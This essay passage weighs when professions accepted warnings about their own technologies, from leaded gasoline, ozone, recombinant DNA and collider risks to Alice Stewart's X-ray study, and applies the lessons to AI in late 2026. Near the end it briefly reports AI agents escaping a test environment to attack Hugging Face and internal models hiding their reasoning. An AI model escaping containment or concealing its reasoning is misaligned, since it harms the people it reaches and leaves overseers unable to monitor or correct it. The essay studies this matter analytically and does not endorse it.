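The other three false alarms were an expected swine flu epidemic in 1976, fears that irradiated food would harm consumers, and an expected return of a corn disease in 1971. Saccharin shows how reasonable a false alarm can be. It caused bladder cancer in rats, and the American government required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats does not seem to operate in people.

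The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since 28 of the 88 hazards were real. But its criteria made it hard for any case to qualify as a false alarm. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so most people would call that warning a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but not in a study of how often warnings are wrong. Many of the 32 unsettled cases may also be false alarms, because it is difficult to show that something is harmless.

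Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases are not a sample of all warnings, so we can't infer from them that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced goes further than their count supports.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in a 1995 book that many environmental alarms had little basis and that precaution stifles innovation. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the cases on their list to him. They classify five as real hazards (acid rain, DDT, global warming and chemical contamination at Love Canal and Times Beach) and none as a false alarm.

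Hansen and Tickner do not fully answer Wildavsky on acid rain, however. He held that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. A 1996 federal assessment found that it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, especially high-elevation spruce and fir, but that most forests were not known to be affected. Hansen and Tickner count the hazard as real because it did some harm, but Wildavsky was also objecting that warnings exaggerated its size.

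### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Histories of ignored warnings tend to leave out cases where insiders judged the risk of a catastrophe negligible and it never happened. For example, at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released could heat more air and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran part of the bomb project.

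Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, worked through the problem and concluded that such a reaction was extremely unlikely. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said he had been completely certain of this when the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Bethe (1946) was more respectful in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calling the public's concern "very well taken" and saying that scientists had to examine the question in great detail.

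Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full argument in 1946. A fire spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. They calculated that this loss would always exceed the energy from fusion. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a pessimistically high rate. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that physicists at Oak Ridge measured the rate in the 1950s and found it lower than Teller's group had assumed.

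The Manhattan Project physicists badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test, because they feared that Germany would build one first. But they did not dismiss the warning that a test might ignite the atmosphere. They checked it with a calculation that could have shown that the fire would spread. Their motive no longer mattered once other people could check the argument and measure the quantity it depended on.

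A dispute about Compton shows that experts may be less careful in deciding how much risk to accept. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 analysis contains no such probability and no basis for deriving one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large. Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so he may have thought a risk of that size acceptable.

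### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, news reports suggested that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might destroy the Earth. The collider would smash gold nuclei together, and the most discussed fear was that this might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it consumed the planet. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the danger, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published its own assessment.

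Both groups gave theoretical reasons why the collider could not produce dangerous strangelets, and physicists generally found these convincing. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The Brookhaven committee used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk, which varied with how cautious its assumptions were.

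Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how both groups described these limits. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that limits as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The committee withdrew that phrase after he criticised it, and its revised calculation lowered the highest limit to 1 in 100,000. With six billion people then alive, that risk equalled 60,000 expected deaths. CERN's main limit was 1 in 50 million, or 120 expected deaths. The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd", but Kent replied that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

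Kent also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which rejected any yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. An equally strict rule for killing everyone would cap the yearly risk at about 1 in 10¹⁵. The limits were only the largest risks consistent with the evidence from nature. Kent did not claim that the collider was dangerous, and he thought the real risk might well be zero.

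Kent concluded that society should agree on acceptable limits before such an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should join the debate. The case supports him on limits, because the committee's worst mistake was about how much risk is acceptable, and physicists had no special expertise in that. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he adds that normal scientific habits are not strict enough here, since even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the whole planet is at risk. He wanted someone assigned to look for flaws in the case for safety.

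Excluding people with a stake in a technology would not by itself stop assessors from underestimating its risks. Hansen and Tickner cite an argument that assessors with a vested interest underestimate risks partly because they assign zero risk to hazards nobody has thought of, but a disinterested assessor could easily do the same. It can also be hard to tell what an assessor stands to gain or lose. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, yet CERN's physicists judged Brookhaven's collider safe. But CERN was planning similar collisions, so an alarm could also have harmed its own work. Kent criticised CERN's physicists even though he had financial support from CERN.

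### What can survival prove?

The collider's safe start in 2000 is poor evidence that the risk was negligible. Suppose someone thought the machine was equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 1% chance of destroying the Earth. After one safe run, the probability that it had the 1% risk would fall only from 50% to 49.7%, because a machine with that risk would also run safely 99 times out of 100.

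Many safe trials are much stronger evidence of safety than a profession's dismissal of the danger. If people repeat an experiment a million times without harm, they can be 95% confident that the risk each time is below about three in a million. This is why the harmless record of recombinant DNA, which biologists themselves had raised the alarm about, is strong evidence that the risk is low.

Kent showed that the Moon's survival through a very large number of natural trials is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. On the committee's most cautious assumptions in the first report, a collider that was almost certain to destroy the Earth would imply that cosmic rays had made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which could not have survived them. But a collider with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would imply only about one such strangelet in the Moon's whole history.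 If the average number is one, the chance of none is 1/e, or about 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would accept. Kent suspects that the committee overlooked this because its argument worked so well against much larger risks.

The survival of humanity is even weaker evidence, because if experts had ever wrongly rejected a warning of human extinction, nobody would be here to record it. A list of extinction warnings that insiders rejected will therefore always make the insiders look right. The case against atmospheric ignition is strong because of the physics of hot nitrogen, and it would be just as strong if nobody had ever tested a bomb.

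### The interests of people who warn

People who give warnings also have careers and self-respect to protect. The 1976 swine flu alarm came from experts whose job was to prevent epidemics. After a new strain infected soldiers in New Jersey that January, the government's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country. One member of the advisory committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Some people later blamed that on a senior official's eagerness to act.

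About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare neurological disease that was more common among vaccinated people. The experts' role may have made them readier to believe the warning, but they also had good reasons to believe it. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

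A profession can also benefit from raising an alarm that appears to go against its interests. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, asks whether the molecular biologists of the 1970s were trying to prevent stricter outside regulation by acting first. The same question applies to AI executives who call for rules they can accept. Their warnings are less convincing if they would benefit from the rules than if the warnings brought them only trouble.

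The worked example reverses for people with an interest in warning. Suppose they warn about 95% of real hazards and 50% of unreal ones. Their warning raises the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to 17%, but if they say there is nothing to fear, the estimate falls to about 1%. This applies to some AI safety researchers. Their field exists because people fear that AI will be hard to control, and some depend on funders who share that fear. They may also be proud of having seen the danger early. If one of them announced that the problem had turned out to be easy, that would be more informative than another warning.

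By the same reasoning, a reassuring statement from someone who has spent decades building AI should change people's minds only a little. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in 2023 deserved more weight because both men were criticising methods they had helped create. Bengio's later warnings are less surprising than his first because he now works on AI safety. Hubinger's warnings are harder to classify, because concern about AI is part of his job but his admission reflects badly on Anthropic and his own team.

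Disinterested people are not always reliable either. The superforecasters had no stake in AI, but they knew less about it than specialists did, and even honest people can't warn of a hazard they don't recognise.

The number of people on each side is also a poor guide. In the worked example, one alarm from a disinterested profession raises the chance of danger to 47%, and a second one, reached independently, would raise it to 88%. If the second profession just trusted the first, the chance would stay at 47%. Safety researchers who learned the same arguments from the same few writers are not independent, and neither are sceptics who trained in the same laboratories.

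Discounting both sides' arguments because of their motives does little to settle whether AI is dangerous. Comparing the premises of those arguments can show what new evidence would help settle it, though this may help onlookers more than the people arguing. In an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues cite, opposing experts on AI risk worked together for months, but their views hardly moved closer.

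People who agree about the probability of a disaster may still disagree about whether to accept it. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, written in late 2023, found few attempts to set a limit on acceptable risk from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said that his own limit might be as high as 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. That is thousands of times Compton's reported limit, but below the 5% that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or a similar disaster. Researchers who want to continue have a motive to call such a risk acceptable, and people devoted to preventing it have a motive to call it intolerable. Kent's proposal to agree on a limit in advance, with help from people who have no stake in the answer, would guard against both biases.

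## What predicted when a profession changed its view?

No single condition preceded every change of view. For leaded gasoline and ozone depletion, where companies were selling the suspect product, the change came after measurements and regulation. Biologists became alarmed about recombinant DNA and mirror life without measuring the hazard, after respected colleagues had changed their minds. Those who stopped this research could keep much of their other work.

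The table covers five changes because molecular biologists changed their view of recombinant DNA twice. "Yes" means that a condition was present before the change, whether or not it contributed.

| | Leaded gasoline | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA, alarm | Recombinant DNA, withdrawal | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1922 | 1974 | 1971 | 1974 (moratorium) | 1992 |
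| Consensus shift | Early 1980s | 1988 | 1974 | 1978 | 2024 |
| Years between | About 60 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 32, or just under 3 from February 2022 |
| Direction | More worried | More worried | More worried | Less worried | More worried |
| Direct measurement of the hazard | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Outsiders with their own funds and methods | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Independent assessment | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
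| Substitute that let people keep their work | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Yes |
| Respected insiders who turned | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulation that came first | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Generational turnover | Possibly | No | No | No | No |

Some of the dates when a profession changed its view are debatable. Most of the National Academy's lead committee still disagreed with Patterson in 1980, but by 1986 the EPA had endorsed Needleman's study of children's teeth and cut the lead limit to 0.1 grams per gallon. Atmospheric scientists mostly accepted the ozone warning long before 1988, when the largest manufacturer conceded. For mirror life, the time it took depends on whether one counts from the 1992 letter, which biologists largely ignored, or from Esvelt's conversation with Relman in 2022.

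### Measurements and the people who made them

The ozone case is the best evidence that measurement changes minds. Research flights over Antarctica ruled out the rival explanations of the ozone hole, and in the same month that the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

A good measurement can also fail to change experts' views for years, as happened with lead. Patterson published his estimate of natural lead levels in 1965, and seven years later the Academy's committee still found no conclusive evidence of harm from low doses. But Patterson had shown how much lead people carried, not how it affected them. Needleman's study came much closer to measuring the harm, and official opinion changed within a few years.

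Biologists stopped their own work in 1974 and 2024 without any measurement, so a profession can change its view without one. When they withdrew the alarm over recombinant DNA, they already knew how weak the K-12 strain was, but the full reports of the mouse experiments appeared after the NIH had relaxed its rules. People defending a product may need a measurement to change their minds, while people who already suspect their own work may need less evidence.

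Professions changed their views on lead, ozone and mirror life after outsiders with their own money and methods got involved. Patterson could contradict Kehoe because he had a cleaner laboratory, Rowland had federal grants, and Open Philanthropy paid for research that synthetic biologists had not thought to do. Patterson fits the pattern only partly, because some of his funders withdrew. The first alarm over recombinant DNA counts against it, since Pollack and Berg both belonged to the field. Outside involvement is also a poor predictor of timing. Patterson's article appeared about 15 years before the shift on lead, while Esvelt's conversation with Relman took place less than three years before the warning about mirror life.

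### Assessments, substitutes and rules

The Ozone Trends Panel is the clearest case of an independent assessment that came before a shift and probably helped cause it. Yet the Academy's 1976 report had also supported Rowland, and most manufacturers outside the aerosol business carried on as before for another 12 years. The difference was probably that the 1988 panel reported a measured ozone loss, while the 1976 committee had only a forecast.

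An assessment can also delay a profession's change of view. The lead industry used the Academy's 1972 report as proof that its product was safe. In the case of mirror life, the researchers changed their minds before the official reviews.

Substitutes were available before several of the changes, but they predict behavior better than belief. SC Johnson's switch to sprays without CFCs in 1975 doesn't show that its chemists agreed with Rowland. But having something else to sell may make a warning easier to believe, since the refrigeration companies, which had no cheap replacement, kept disputing the science for a decade after the aerosol companies had lost interest in the argument. The scientists who gave up on mirror cells had the equivalent of a substitute, because they could continue with mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. The European aerosol makers are the counterexample, since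 they had substitutes and denied it.

Respected insiders changed their minds before all three of the biologists' shifts, but not before either of the industrial ones, which took much longer. This pattern is partly circular, because a profession's shift consists of insiders changing their minds. It helps predict a shift only when a few well-known people change their minds well before the rest. Berg postponed his experiment almost three years before the moratorium, which is early enough to be useful, but Glass changed his mind less than a year before he and 37 others published their warning. Insiders also don't always move toward greater concern. Watson joined the call for a moratorium in 1974, but by February 1975 he wanted to end it.

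Regulation can push people's opinions about a risk in either direction, because it changes what they stand to lose. It came before the specialists' shift on lead and DuPont's promise on CFCs. The EPA ordered refiners to cut lead six years before Needleman published his best-known study, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol six months before DuPont made its promise. Rules like these can change opinion because people have less reason to defend a product that the law is already phasing out. But the NIH's guidelines and the threat of legislation also came before the biologists' shift towards reassurance, and gave them a reason to want that shift.

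### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, we would expect a profession to accept warnings about its technology when the people who built their careers on it retire.

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested the principle on British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among those who accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. Age therefore helped predict who would resist longest, but most scientists changed their minds within ten years, so the shift did not depend mainly on older opponents dying. Hektoen International,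 a medical humanities journal, gives the number of scientists as 78 and reports only that age had no influence. It also describes a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones.

Younger scientists may still be more adventurous. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analyzed nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. The pairing most likely to try newer ideas was a young first author with a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory. But researchers who are more willing to try promising ideas may not be more willing to accept that their own work is dangerous.

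*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested whether a leading scientist's death opens a field to other people, which is a different version of the principle. The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

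For each star scientist who had died, the study used a program that compares articles' wording and keywords to find the work most closely related to the papers from the scientist's last five years. This produced 3,076 small subfields, which were matched with 31,142 subfields around papers by similar scientists who were still alive. Each matching paper had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and its senior author was within five years of the dead scientist's age. The study then compared how publication changed in the two groups after the death, excluding the stars' own papers.

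Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years, the rise fully offset the fall. The increase was larger among highly cited papers, at about 38% for those that ended up in the most cited 1%. The newcomers were mostly researchers from other fields rather than the star's old rivals, and the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield.

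Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star who was still in the field. The stars themselves do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals, since fewer than 1% of the stars sat on grant review panels. But fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

This is much better evidence than a comparison of old and young scientists, because the timing of a death is close to accidental, especially in the 41% of cases where it was sudden. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, not opinions, so their data don't show that the stars had been wrong or that anyone changed their mind after a star died. They also warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure.

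Of the five shifts in the table, only the one over lead took long enough for turnover to explain it. The EPA assigned its first lead regulation to two young men after Kehoe had retired, but the Academy's 1972 committee still used him as a consultant. In the other cases, the same people changed their minds. Curtiss stopped fearing work with K-12 within three years, and Glass turned against mirror cells after two decades of related work.

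### How much can five shifts show?

The table's five columns cover few of the 128 possible combinations of seven predictors that can each be present or absent. Several predictors also occur together. A measurement encourages regulation, regulation creates a market for substitutes, and substitutes make the measurement easier to accept, so nobody can tell from these cases how much each contributed. Several of the "partly" entries could reasonably be "yes" or "no", and it is hard to judge them fairly when the outcome is already known.

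The profession also changed its view in all of these cases. To find out whether measurement predicts such a change, we would need to know how often scientists measured a hazard and their profession permanently ignored the result. Testing the list on a case that wasn't used to make it would be a modest safeguard.

### Alice Stewart and X-rays in pregnancy

In the 1950s the Oxford physician Alice Stewart set out to learn why more British children were getting leukaemia. At the time, doctors often X-rayed pregnant women to see how the fetus was lying or whether its head would fit through the pelvis. The Medical Research Council, a public body, refused to fund her study. According to the Royal College of Physicians (2018), she used a £1,000 charitable grant and spent most of it on train fares to ask 203 local health departments to help interview mothers.

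Her team compared children who had died of cancer with living children of the same sex and age. In the 1958 analysis of 1,299 pairs, 178 mothers of the dead children reported an abdominal X-ray during the pregnancy, and 93 mothers of the living children did. The odds of cancer were about twice as high after an X-ray.

Critics reasonably objected that a grieving mother might try harder than other mothers to remember X-rays. Stewart's team had tried to check the mothers' reports against medical records. *Childhood cancer after prenatal exposure to diagnostic X-ray examinations in Britain* (Mole, 1990) cites a later analysis in which records confirmed about 64% of the reported X-rays and contradicted 5%, with the same proportions in both groups of mothers. Records for the rest were often missing.

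The Medical Research Council then commissioned a study from three leading epidemiologists, including Richard Doll. Among 39,166 children whose mothers had been X-rayed, they found 9 cases of leukaemia, compared with about 10.5 expected at the normal rate. This was strong evidence against a doubling of the risk, but not against a smaller increase. If X-rays had raised the risk by 40%, the expected number would have been about 15, and there would still have been about an 8% chance of finding 9 or fewer.

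In 1962 Brian MacMahon published a study of 734,243 American children, using hospital records instead of mothers' memories to identify those exposed to X-rays before birth. Cancer deaths were about 40% more common among the exposed children.

Official bodies accepted the link sooner than some specialists did. By 1972 a United Nations committee was calculating the risk from a given dose. Wakeford (1995) judged that X-rays were probably the cause, and Doll, long Stewart's most prominent critic, came to agree. Slides from ICNIRP (2008), a radiation safety commission, list objections that two other specialists were still raising in 1999. One was that twins do not have more cancer than other children, even though doctors X-rayed them more often. Mole had found that the number of extra cancers per X-ray was similar in twins and single births, which supports Stewart.

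Doctors' practice changed differently from their opinions. Mole's figures conflict with the University of Cambridge's *Seeing the fetal skeleton*, which calls Stewart's study "the final blow" to obstetric X-rays. British doctors sharply reduced the dose to the fetus in 1957 and early 1958, mainly because they feared that radiation would damage the genes the child would later pass on. The government committee that reviewed the practice did not list Stewart's papers among its references. The odds ratio for cancer after an X-ray fell from 1.62 for children born just before 1958 to 1.23 for those born in the four years after. In the 1970s doctors were again X-raying pregnant women about as often as in the mid-1950s, although with fewer films each time. A presentation to the National Academies (2021) puts the British rate at 10% to 15% of pregnancies between 1950 and 1975.

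Ultrasound came into wider use from about 1972, and by the 1980s doctors seldom X-rayed a fetus. Lambert, in *Radiation*, cites 1993 guidance that obstetricians should not consider X-rays if another method was available. He also cites Doll's estimate that pelvic X-rays in pregnancy had caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or about 75 cases a year in Britain.

Of the seven predictors, the availability of a substitute fits this case best. Ultrasound let obstetricians keep examining the fetus, and they largely gave up X-rays once they had it. Measurement fits less well, because MacMahon's study came about two decades before X-rays became rare. Stewart was an outsider with her own methods, but she had very little money, and the Medical Research Council never gave her another grant. The independent test came first and gave the wrong result, even though the people who ran it had no apparent stake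 in X-rays. Doll's change of view and Britain's specific regulations on medical radiation, which date from 1988, both came too late to have caused the change in practice. Turnover could have contributed over thirty years, but nobody seems to have compared older and younger doctors.

The case also suggests a predictor that was not on the list, a separate reason to make the same change. British doctors seem to have first reduced the danger because they feared inherited damage, just as car makers needed unleaded fuel to protect catalytic converters. That fear may have been exaggerated, because studies of the children of Japanese bomb survivors found no confirmed increase in mutations.

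Money explains the doctors' resistance less well than the lead industry's, since British hospital doctors presumably earned little or nothing extra from an X-ray. They may have disliked hearing that an examination meant to protect mothers and babies was killing some of the children. But Doll's doubts were about method, and his own study gave him reason for them.

### Which predictors are present for AI in late 2026?

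The clearest match is that respected insiders have changed their minds. Bengio and Hinton did so in 2023, three years ago, and Berg's first doubts came about three years before the moratorium. More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The consensus may therefore be shifting, although the survey question was about policy, not the size of the danger.

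Researchers have also measured some misbehaviour. AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and employees say that some internal models hide their reasoning. These findings are more like Patterson's than Needleman's, because they show that a condition for harm exists but don't show catastrophic harm. Unlike the Antarctic flights, they also don't distinguish between the rival explanations, since LeCun can blame poor containment and Russell's supporters can blame the agents' goals. LeCun's explanation will look stronger if companies build good containment and the escapes stop even as models improve, and weaker if more capable models keep escaping from well-designed tests.

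Researchers outside AI companies have funding, including from Coefficient Giving, but they lack independent access to the evidence. Patterson could collect snow on a mountain without asking Ethyl, but nobody can study an unreleased model without the company's permission. AI companies therefore control the data somewhat as Kehoe's laboratory controlled the data on lead.

Both leading companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups that let it redact confidential information and request delays. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR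 had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent other scientists from fully checking METR's conclusion. The evaluators also examine one company at a time, whereas the Ozone Trends Panel reanalysed nearly all the relevant data.

Regulation has started but is weak. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit what they build the way the EPA limited lead in gasoline. The effect of turnover is hard to judge. In the 2023 survey, researchers with at least 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried than the rest, so concern might grow as they retire, though probably only a little, and slowly compared with the pace of AI development.

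The earlier cases are a poor guide to AI because people could still act on the evidence after serious harms such as the ozone hole and the cancers Stewart found, which they could not do after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The researchers who gave up on mirror life faced the same problem and stopped on the basis of argument alone.

AI companies also have no substitute as convenient as ultrasound. A company could stop training more capable models and keep selling and improving its existing ones, but its customers might then leave for a competitor that had not stopped. A limit on every developer would reduce that problem, much as the Montreal Protocol did for CFC manufacturers.
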